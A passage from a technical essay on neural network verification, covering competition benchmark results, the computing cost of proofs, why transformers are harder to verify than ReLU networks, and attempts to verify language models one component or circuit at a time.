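The lattice networks are the clearest example of why parameter count can be a poor measure of verification difficulty. They naturally have several separate computation paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the proposer stacked the paths into one, which filled the weight matrices with zeros. The files can therefore contain up to 67 million parameters, many of which are zeros that have no effect. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can make progress by dividing the input square into smaller squares.

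The image generator instances involve pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels, but only the five numbers that determine each picture can vary. One network generates a road scene from these numbers, which are the distance to the car ahead and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance while the five numbers vary within small ranges. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce from those ranges, not photographs from a real camera.

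Perturbations can also be tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after a slight camera movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, but a robot's camera shakes far more than the benchmark allows for, so the proofs would be of little use on a robot.

The specifications for VGG16 range from letting one pixel change to letting every pixel change slightly, which affects memory as well as precision. Linear bounds need a coefficient for each pair of neuron and input. An early layer of VGG16 has about 3.2 million neurons, so a full table for all 150,528 inputs would need about 1.9 terabytes at four bytes per entry, but the graphics card has only 24 gigabytes. If only the three colour values of one pixel may change, the table shrinks to about 39 megabytes. Tools can avoid storing the full table because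 each neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, but those patches grow in deeper layers.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify this memory as a practical limit on verification. Standard implementations keep the weights and the coefficients on a single accelerator. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread them over several accelerators by adapting two methods used to train large models. This allows larger networks to fit in memory, but it does not reduce the number of cases that branch and bound may have to examine.

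Verifiers can also fail to reach an answer on small networks. The vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters, account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle. Another benchmark contains three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each, nearly all of which can take only two values. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the benchmark's 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of them.

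### What a query costs

α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds for a typical proof about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. That figure excludes the program's start-up time of 5.6 seconds, which the organisers measured on trivial networks.

A forward pass through one of these networks needs about 13,000 multiplications, one per weight. At a billion multiplications per second, a modest rate for a single processor core, that takes 13 microseconds, so the proof takes roughly as long as 150,000 forward passes. In the same time, an engineer could test a grid of about 11 values for each of the five inputs, but everything between the grid points would remain unchecked. The proof is a better use of that time for a check that happens once per network.

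The CIFAR-100 networks use each weight at no more than 1,024 positions in the image, so with 3.8 million parameters, a forward pass needs at most about 3.9 billion multiplications. At a trillion per second, which the A10G can exceed, that takes no more than four milliseconds. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs on these networks took around 20 seconds, or at least 5,000 times as long. These ratios are estimates from arithmetic, and the true figures depend on how efficiently the software uses the card, but the estimates would have to be off by a factor of thousands for a proof on every request to add little computing time.

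Hard queries cost far more. The 2,994 timeouts among Kaulen's 60,000 queries, at 1,000 seconds each, used

$$2{,}994 \times 1{,}000 \text{ s} = 2{,}994{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 830 \text{ hours},$$

or almost 35 days on one machine, without producing an answer. Spread over all 60,000 queries, this comes to about 50 seconds each, before counting any time on the queries that succeeded. A service that received one such query per second and applied the same time limit would need about 50 machines just for the proofs that never finish.

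A shorter time limit would reduce the computation needed but leave more queries unanswered. This is a problem for researchers measuring a network's robustness, because every timeout leaves its certified accuracy uncertain. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on certified training, since a better training method is of limited use if proving the guarantee takes too much computation.

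He built the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark from these queries. It has 10 queries for each of the six networks: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken it between 10 and 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000, and three on which it had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33 and NeuralSAT 20. For 21 of the queries, no tool found a proof or a counterexample.

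The times also vary a lot between tools. On one of these queries, NeuralSAT found a proof in 14 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 69 and vibecheck took 246. On many others, NeuralSAT failed where α,β-CROWN succeeded. An operator could run several verifiers in parallel and take the first answer, but would have to pay for every run.

### Where verification is practical

Verification works best when a network is small, has few inputs, and can be checked before release. ACAS Xu has been the standard example since Katz and colleagues used it to test Reluplex in 2017. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Four properties apply to every network and another six apply to a single network each, which gives 186 checks.

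The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but this is still the clearest sign of how much the methods have improved, because the networks and properties have stayed the same. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so about a quarter of the checks exposed a violation, which is useful to an engineer who can still change the network or put a safeguard around it.

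Verifiers also work well on controllers. In the control tasks of the cersyve benchmark, two to six numbers describe the machine's state. A neural network serves as a safety certificate by marking some of these states as safe. The verifier has to show that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that a machine starting in a marked state never leaves the marked set. The property covers the entire bounded state space, so the proof doesn't have to be repeated around each new input. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve instances in one to three seconds each and found counterexamples for the rest. The proposers supplied both a basic and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, which may explain the even split.

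A related approach proves that a controller brings a machine to rest. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the machine settles. If it falls at every state in a region, the controller cannot leave the machine circling there forever. *Clip and Verify*, a set of slides by the α,β-CROWN team, gives the example of proving that a quadrotor drone can steady itself from every starting point in a set $S$. The proof requires a function $f$ to be positive throughout $S$, so the slides express the task as a search for a point $x$ in $S$ with $f(x) \le 0$. If a verifier shows that the lowest possible value of $f$ on $S$ is above zero, no such point exists and the proof is complete.

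The competition's quadrotor benchmark has 80 instances of this kind. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each settled all of them, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs hold for a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

Each check in these benchmarks covers one step, or a condition that engineers have reduced to one step. Sometimes engineers want to check a controller over time instead. The controller's output moves the machine, the new position becomes the next input, and any overestimate in the verifier's ranges can grow from step to step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate friendly competition for such systems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks.

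Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some specifications require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the several hundred sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 instances. A group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied networks that predict settings for a power grid. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions about how badly those predictions could violate the grid's limits.

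All these checks can run offline, so an aircraft maker loses little by waiting an hour or even a week for a proof.

### A verifier written by an AI model

The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, mixed-integer programming and several other known methods. It also has its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

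Vibecheck settled 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN in the regular track and gave no wrong answers there. It also came second in the extended track. Two people with an AI agent came this close in two months, while α,β-CROWN builds on years of published research by a large group. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier from the same university. It came eleventh, but it was entered in only about half of the benchmarks and does not use a graphics card.

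The two-month project also built on earlier work. Bak has built verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition. The main algorithms were already published, several strong tools had public code, and thousands of test problems were available from previous competitions. For someone with Bak's experience, writing a competitive verifier is now a small project. A company with an unusual network design could plausibly commission a verifier for it, whereas before it might have had to wait for a research group to take an interest.

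Vibecheck is still slow to run. It typically took three to five seconds on an ACAS Xu proof, longer than α,β-CROWN took, and the two tools took about the same time on many of the CIFAR-100 proofs. Vibecheck also left 27 of the 60 certified-training queries unsettled. AI agents may well find better ways to choose slopes and splits, and the gaps between existing tools suggest that proofs could be faster. But the hardness results apply to every verifier, including any that AI agents write. A better verifier can settle queries about more of the networks people care about, but if the specification is local, it still has to do a separate proof for each new input.

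## Why are transformers harder to verify than earlier networks?

In a ReLU network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, so the only operation a verifier has to approximate is ReLU, a function of one number with two straight pieces. A transformer also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, exponentiates them and divides by them. These operations all add slack to the bounds, and splitting reduces the slack but never removes it completely. Text causes two more problems, because words are discrete and a language model reads its own output.

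### Multiplying uncertain numbers

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the input. Suppose that each is a single number, $q$ or $k$, between −1 and 1. To get an upper bound, a linear verifier needs a flat plane that lies above the curved surface $qk$. Two planes are natural candidates:

$$qk \le q - k + 1, \qquad qk \le k - q + 1.$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1. The second plane matches it, but the first gives 3. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the first plane matches the product and the second gives 3.

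Liu, Zhang and Zhao explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) that the standard method, which Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced in 2020, always uses the first plane. This is sound, but it loses precision wherever the second plane is lower. Taking the lower plane at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would have a bend in it, and the number of planes would grow exponentially as the verifier carried such bounds through the network.

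Liu and colleagues' tool, BuFFeT, gets around this with the identity $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$. The bend is now a ReLU, and verifiers already have good ways of replacing a ReLU with a line. If the line has slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the bound in the example becomes

$$qk \;\le\; (1-\alpha)(q - k + 1) + \alpha\,(k - q + 1).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives one of the two planes, and setting it to one half gives a constant bound of 1. One version of BuFFeT picks a plane by a simple rule, and another searches for the mixture that best helps prove the property.

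In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) mix earlier bounds directly and also derive adjustable bounds from the tangents of quadratic curves. They report that both methods verify many instances that earlier methods could not, and that the bounds improve more on deeper networks.

Better planes still leave an error, which for the first plane is $(1 + q)(1 - k)$ and can be as large as 4. If the verifier splits the range of $q$ at zero and fits a new plane to each half, the largest error falls to 2, and splitting each half again reduces it to 1. For a ReLU, a single split at zero eliminates the error.

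The number of products is also large. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 124 million parameters, 12 attention heads per layer and queries of 64 numbers, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). In a 100-token text, each head compares 5,050 pairs of positions, so computing one layer's scores takes about 3.9 million products. Multiplying the attention weights by the values takes as many again. If the whole text is uncertain, nearly all of these products multiply two uncertain numbers.

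### Softmax ties all positions together

Softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, so raising one weight lowers the others. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this. Suppose a position draws on two others, both with a value of 10, and each score may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the output is exactly 10 whatever the scores are. Taken separately, each weight satisfies

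$$0.119 \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.881.$$

Multiplying by 10 and adding gives an output between about 2.4 and 17.6. The upper figure would require both weights to be 0.881 at once. The bound can get much worse with more positions. If 100 positions have widely uncertain scores, each weight on its own could be close to 1, so the upper bound approaches 1,000.

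This slack compounds from layer to layer. Suppose each later layer uses the previous layer's outputs as its values, again with two positions and scores between −1 and 1. The true output is still 10 at every layer.

| Layers | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 54.7 |
| 12 | almost 0 | about 8,900 |

The table optimistically assumes that the scores stay between −1 and 1. In a transformer, the next layer's queries and keys also come from these outputs. If the ranges of a query and a key both double, the range of their product quadruples. Scores between −4 and 4 would let each weight vary from 0.0003 to 0.9997, which barely limits where the model could be attending. Practical verifiers keep some of the connection between the weights by using linear bounds instead of plain intervals, but they still lose part of it at every layer.

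Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (*Vertex-Softmax*, 2026) remove the slack in the two-score example by bounding the weighted average directly. They prove that the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range, with high scores on the smallest values and low scores on the rest. After sorting the values, a program only has to try each cut-off between high and low scores, so for $K$ positions it checks $K + 1$ cases instead of $2^K$. If both values are 10, the bounds are exactly 10. If the values are 10 and 12, the bounds are 10.24 and 11.76, whereas bounding the weights separately gives 2.6 and 19.4.

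They also prove that no method that uses only the range of each score can do better. Any improvement requires information beyond those ranges. For example, if the two scores always rise and fall together, the weights stay at one half and the output for values 10 and 12 is always 11, but the separate ranges still allow an output of 10.24.

The new bound greatly improves results on small image classifiers. One of the models in the paper distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 patches of each image as tokens. With pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified test images, while the new bound certified 77.8%. At 0.05, the average lower bound on the score gap between the correct class and the other was −74.5 with CROWN and −2.1 with the new method, so most of CROWN's figure came from looseness in its bound.

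The gains were smaller on harder tasks. For a model that reads all ten digits, the certified share at a change of 0.03 rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested a complete block, with attention and a feed-forward network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Combining their bound with CROWN raised the certified share at a change of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%.

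Longer inputs can also be harder to verify. In synthetic tests with the new bound, the certified share fell from 18% with four positions to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. Slack in the bound explains only part of this drop, because the smallest margins that attacks could find also shrank as positions were added, which left less room for any proof. Length alone does not determine difficulty, since a second zero-or-one classifier, with 49 patches, had a higher certified share than the one with 16.

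### Dividing by an uncertain number

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. For the vector $(s, -s)$, with $s$ between 1 and 3, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is $s$, so the normalised vector is always $(1, -1)$. A verifier that bounds the first entry and the standard deviation separately can show only that the first normalised entry lies between $1/3$ and $3$.

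The bounds get much looser if the verifier can't rule out a standard deviation close to zero. Software usually adds a small constant, often $10^{-5}$, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the variance could be zero, the divisor may be as small as 0.003, and the bound on an entry of 3 could grow to about 950. A verifier can cap this at $\sqrt{n-1}$, the largest size an entry can have in a normalised vector of $n$ numbers. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, the cap is about 28, which is still very loose because most normalised entries are around 1 in size.

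Batch normalisation avoids the problem. It divides by numbers that stay fixed after training, so the step is linear at inference and a verifier can handle it exactly. But a proof about a model that uses batch normalisation does not apply to one that uses layer normalisation.

### A small ball may contain no sentence

For images, local robustness covers every small change to the pixels, and nearly all of these changes give a valid image. For text, verifiers usually apply the change to the embeddings. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 token embeddings in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A small ball around the embedding of "cold" may contain no other token's embedding, in which case the proof is correct but covers no other sentence. A ball large enough to include "frigid" also contains many vectors that are not the embedding of any token.

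Another option is to build the region from the synonyms themselves. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings for each token, which is the smallest region that contains them all and every blend of them. One such blend is the vector halfway between "cold" and "frosty". The verifier then considers every combination of points from these regions. A proof holds for every real sentence in the set, but a counterexample may contain a blend that doesn't correspond to any word.

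For short texts, running the model on every variant can be better, and the result is exact. Ten words with five choices each give about 9.8 million sentences, which takes under three hours at 1,000 sentences per second. Twenty such words would take about 3,000 years. Neither approach covers paraphrases that add or remove words, unless someone specifies those too.

The competition's sentence classifiers avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the transformer out of the verification. Ladner and colleagues explain that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence and its paraphrases into vectors. The verifier then checks only a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, over a box around those vectors. A proof covers any paraphrase whose vector falls inside the box, but it does not show whether a new paraphrase's vector will. The 662 counterexamples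 that the winning tool found are points in a 30-dimensional space and may not correspond to any sentence.

A robustness property for text may also be false, in which case a sound verifier cannot prove it. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one content word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since near-synonyms can call for different continuations.

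### Each output becomes an input

A proof about one forward pass of a language model covers only the next token. If a verifier can prove that the same token scores highest for every prompt in the region, it can treat that token as fixed and go on to the next step. The prompt can still vary within the region, so the verifier has to bound the effects of that variation again at every step.

If either of two tokens could have the highest score, the verifier has to follow both. Two possibilities at each step give about a million continuations after 20 tokens. Requiring proof of a single top-scoring token at every step is also difficult. If the verifier succeeded on 99% of steps, independently, it would verify a whole 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. When the surrounding program draws tokens at random, even one fixed prompt has many possible answers, so the specification has to fix the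 random numbers or cover every token the program might draw.

A specification could instead allow different wordings as long as every answer is acceptable, but somebody would then have to define "acceptable" mathematically. Even if answers are limited to 500 tokens, which avoids the undecidability results for unlimited text, there are far too many possible answers to check one by one.

### What the tools have handled so far

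Research on verifying transformers began with small classifiers. Shi and colleagues' 2020 method is still a common baseline. Liu and colleagues compared it with BuFFeT on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT encoder. Each model had 140 verification tasks that perturbed the embeddings of selected words. BuFFeT gave tighter results on most of the 1,400 tasks but took longer.

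In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as a method for certifying large transformers. DeepT represents uncertain numbers as zonotopes, in which each number is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If two numbers depend on the same unknown, subtracting one from the other can cancel it. Zonotopes therefore preserve some of the dependencies between numbers that intervals lose, although DeepT still has to approximate products and softmax.

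*Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that verifying a transformer took seconds while running it took milliseconds. Graphics cards are built for large, regular multiplications, and computing bounds is less regular. For example, suppose $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between −2 and 4. The upper bound on $y$ is 10, which uses the upper end of $x_1$ but the lower end of $x_2$ because the second weight is negative. The lower bound uses the opposite ends and is −2. The program therefore has to treat positive and negative weights differently, and it also moves a lot of data in and out of memory. The Faith framework reorganised this work and ran 2.6 times as fast as existing frameworks on average. This speedup is useful for researchers but small compared with the roughly thousandfold gap between verifying a transformer and running it.

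GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound from ReLU to other nonlinear operations. Its developers also proposed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, a fairly direct test of what current tools can do with attention. The benchmark's two models classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and each has three attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

| | First model | Second model |
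|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The proposers deliberately made the models shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The specification allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255, and tools have 100 seconds per instance. The proposers removed images where an attack had found a counterexample and images that a basic CROWN-like method could already verify, then kept 100 images for each model.

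The 2026 results for these 200 instances were as follows. No tool found a counterexample.

| Tool | Proofs reported |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for every instance, usually in 1 to 1.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN took from about a second to a minute on the instances it proved. If all of ACT's proofs are correct, the benchmark is solved. But as many as 77 of them rest on ACT alone, and a faulty tool that labelled every instance robust would probably get the same perfect score, because the proposers removed images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, for wrong results or missing counterexamples, and it settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far fewer than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have an unusually good method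 for attention, but until another tool confirms the remaining proofs, 123 is the safer count of proved instances.

Even 200 correct proofs would concern very small models. Ladner and Althoff worked with several open-weight language models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, whose names give their approximate parameter counts in billions. Llama 3.2 1B is small for a language model, but it has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. Parameter count can be misleading, but the benchmark's models are also much smaller in depth and input length. They have two or three layers and at most 16 patches, while even the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers and reads up to 1,024 tokens.

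Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they analyse layers separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise proves properties of attention in only the first two layers of GPT-2.

### What faster hardware would change

Faster chips and more memory would help most with computing bounds. If all the tokens in a 100-token GPT-2 prompt are uncertain, there are 76,800 uncertain inputs. The feed-forward network in each layer has 3,072 hidden neurons per token, so a full table of linear coefficients for one layer's hidden neurons would take about 94 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Several accelerators together could already hold that. A faster machine would also compute each bound sooner, but it would speed up the model too, so the time for a proof, measured in forward passes, would stay about the same.

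A faster machine computes a loose bound sooner but does not tighten it. A verifier can use the saved time for splitting, but if each split doubles the number of cases, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more splits, while a single GPT-2 layer has millions of uncertain products. Methods that compute tighter bounds have helped more on some small models. Vertex-Softmax nearly quadrupled the certified share on one task and ran faster than α-CROWN.

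More computing power would not help where the verified region of embedding space contains no sentences, where the property is false, or where nobody has defined an acceptable answer. Layer normalisation is the only obstacle that a developer could design out, by training the model with batch normalisation instead. That change could affect the model's performance, and it would not make products, softmax or generation any easier to verify.

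## Can a language model be verified one part at a time?

A proof about one part of a language model carries over to the whole model only if the other parts' effect on the output is also bounded. Researchers have done this in very small transformers by bounding every part. Engineers can also design a system so that the verified part determines the output. Neither approach has yet produced a proof about an ordinary language model.

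The difficulty is that every attention head and feed-forward network adds to the same vector, from which the model computes the token scores. Without a final normalisation, the contributions to a score simply add up. Suppose a text contains an open double quotation mark, and let $m$ be the score for a closing double quote minus the score for a single one. Then

$$m = m_{\text{part}} + m_{\text{rest}}.$$

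If a verifier proves that one head always contributes at least 3, but the rest of the model can contribute anything between −5 and 5, then $m$ may be as low as −2 and the model may choose the wrong quote. To complete the proof, the verifier must also show that the rest of the model always contributes more than −3, which is most of the original problem. The parts also affect each other, since later layers use the head's output.

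### Bounding every path in a tiny model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers small enough to analyse completely. They trained 151 of them, from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward network or normalisation. The researchers wanted to prove how accurate the models are over all possible inputs. There are only $64^4$ of these, about 16.8 million, so a program can run the model on every one. On average the models get 99.92% right.

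The aim was to prove nearly the same figure with far less computation, using knowledge of how the models work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to. On the input 62, 62, 62, 63, for example, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 62s split the rest. Another path runs from the last number to the output, bypassing attention. Its effect is small, but the proofs still have to bound it.

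One strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of different smaller numbers cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of those numbers would alone, so it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. That leaves 87,360 combinations, each with a few variants. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Their 100 sub-cubic strategies avoid checking every combination by bounding parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst case for each.

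| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 98.45% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 83.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2 million | 80.6% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 63.7% |

The models' true accuracy is the same in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The cubic proof needs about 30,000 times fewer operations than the exhaustive one, and its guarantee is only 1.5 percentage points lower. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by at least 15 more points. The sub-cubic variants all take about the same amount of computation at this size, partly because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices.

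The cubic proof would save even more computation on longer inputs. There are about $10^{18}$ possible inputs of ten numbers, but the cubic proof would need only about 200 million operations, because its operation count grows with the square of the input length. The bound might be worse, though, because in an input with one 63 and nine 62s, the 63 gets only about 28% of the attention.

Proofs that take less compute give weaker guarantees, and much of the weakening comes from small errors that cannot be proved harmless. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, in which one component is about 620 times as large as the next. Replacing the whole product with that component therefore introduces only a small error. But if each matrix is simplified separately, the proof must allow for the leftover pieces combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of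 magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

The models use vectors of 32 numbers, and two random directions in 32 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18. A worst-case proof has to assume an overlap of 1 at each of the three joins between four matrices. By a rough calculation, the proof can therefore overestimate the error by a factor of $\sqrt{32}^{\,3}$, or about 180.

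Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. Better understanding did help in their experiments, where proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when a model's attention scores were closer to the one-component description. But if the noise has no structure, even a perfect understanding of the main mechanism would leave a large gap in the proof.

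### Training a model that can become a program

Another option is to restrict the model during training so that every part of it is easy to read. Dan Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs. In these models, an attention head can only copy a value from a matching position or add up values from several positions, and a feed-forward network acts as a lookup table. Software can convert the trained network into Python code. A proof about that code leaves no part of the program unverified.

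In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the approach on nine small tasks. They used an existing tool to translate the trained model and the definition of a correct answer into logical constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 then searched all inputs up to a given length, over a small set of symbols, for one that the model answers incorrectly. They accepted a counterexample only after running the Python program on it. If Z3 finds no counterexample, the proof still depends on the constraints matching the program.

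In one task, the model has to replace each value with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program got every answer in its sampled test set right, but the solver found that it fails on a sequence of seven 4s. It counts them correctly but outputs 6, because 7 was never an answer in the training data and the program has no label for it. Random tests are unlikely to find this error. With six symbols, only one in 46,656 sequences of length seven repeats the same symbol throughout, so a test of 2,000 random sequences of that length has about a 96% chance of including none of them.

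Exhaustive testing of a similar model found wrong answers on 42 of 335,922 inputs, and in each of those 42 a value occurred six or seven times. Lee and colleagues then added examples with large counts and retrained five models, all of which answered every input correctly.

The usual accuracy figure counts output tokens separately, so it can be high even when most complete answers are wrong. The best addition model initially got 75% of the tokens right but only 2.7% of the complete answers. Changes to the training raised the share of correct complete answers to 76%, but verification still found an error among the sums of two one-digit numbers.

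The solver became too slow as inputs grew longer. On a harder version of the counting task, it took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, including a start marker. At length eight it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on every input instead. With six symbols and seven free positions, there are only 279,936 inputs. Each additional position multiplies that number by six, so testing every input works only when inputs are short.

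The restrictions also make the models harder to train. One addition model was 90.5% accurate while it could still blend several choices, but the program extracted from it at that point was only 14.2% accurate. The code can also be hard to understand. Lee and colleagues studied two programs for ranking values by frequency, each over 2,000 lines long, and could explain particular errors but not the full algorithm.

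For simpler programs, a proof can cover inputs of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small language whose programs count how often some condition has held so far. A program that checks whether brackets balance, for instance, counts opening and closing brackets, and requires that the closing count never exceed the opening count and that the two be equal at the end. They translate such programs into a language for embedded control software, so that an existing checker can compare two programs on every possible text.

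For 15 of 18 test languages, Jiang and colleagues' tool constructed a simplified program and proved it equivalent to the original within the five-minute limit. The general problem is undecidable, so some failures are unavoidable. Theorists have linked C-RASP to the tasks that transformers can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones. But the tool searches for programs directly rather than extracting them from trained transformers, so its proofs do not apply to any existing model.

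### Approximating a transformer with an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which each token moves numerical weight from state to state. Standard algorithms can compare such machines and check their properties.

The method assumes a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, and it sets a maximum text length. It builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and enters the model's output for each combination. If the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few rows, a small automaton reproduces the model exactly on texts up to the maximum length. If the rank is only approximately low, the automaton is approximate too, and the error bound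 depends on what compressing the table discards.

With a 50,000-token vocabulary and beginnings of just two tokens, the table has 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues say the table's exponential growth prevented them from trying the method on real transformers. They also leave open what kind of automaton a practical model would need.

One step in the argument, rewriting attention as a recurrent network, needs repair. A recurrent network reads a text token by token, but this one uses the last token's query from the start, before it has read that token. The table does not need this step, because the transformer can supply the entries directly.

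The second half of the proposal compares a model's samples against a known automaton. This gives a statistical certificate, not a proof, and the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with text length. The test can distinguish a small difference from one three times as large, but a model whose difference falls between the two may pass or fail.

### A verified circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

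Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to verify a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out one task, inside a much larger model. The paper covers three settings. Direct verification encodes the circuit itself for a solver, and this worked in a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task. Surrogate-mediated verification trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and checks a proposed program against that network. In one such test, a program agreed with all the examples used to select it but failed on an input of three tokens. Verified distillation replaces the model's attention mechanism with a program.

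Somani turned to distillation at GPT-2 scale because the search for an existing circuit had failed. The best candidate for closing quotation marks had 17 connections and was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit included all 144 attention heads.

The model was also not standard. Somani trained it with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear version of softmax, and a similarly simple activation function. Somani then used further training to remove layer normalisation, and the model still predicted text almost as well as before. Next, Somani replaced two attention heads with programs that choose positions by simple rules, and adjusted only the weights that carry information through those heads.

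The final circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first feed-forward network and one program head to the scores for a single and a double closing quote. Somani proved four properties of this circuit over a list of 1,280 prompts, half requiring a single closing quote and half a double.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit gives the correct quote a higher score than the other one on every prompt. |
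| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice. |
| Necessity | Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts. |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same if each entry of the circuit's final vector changes by up to 0.01. |

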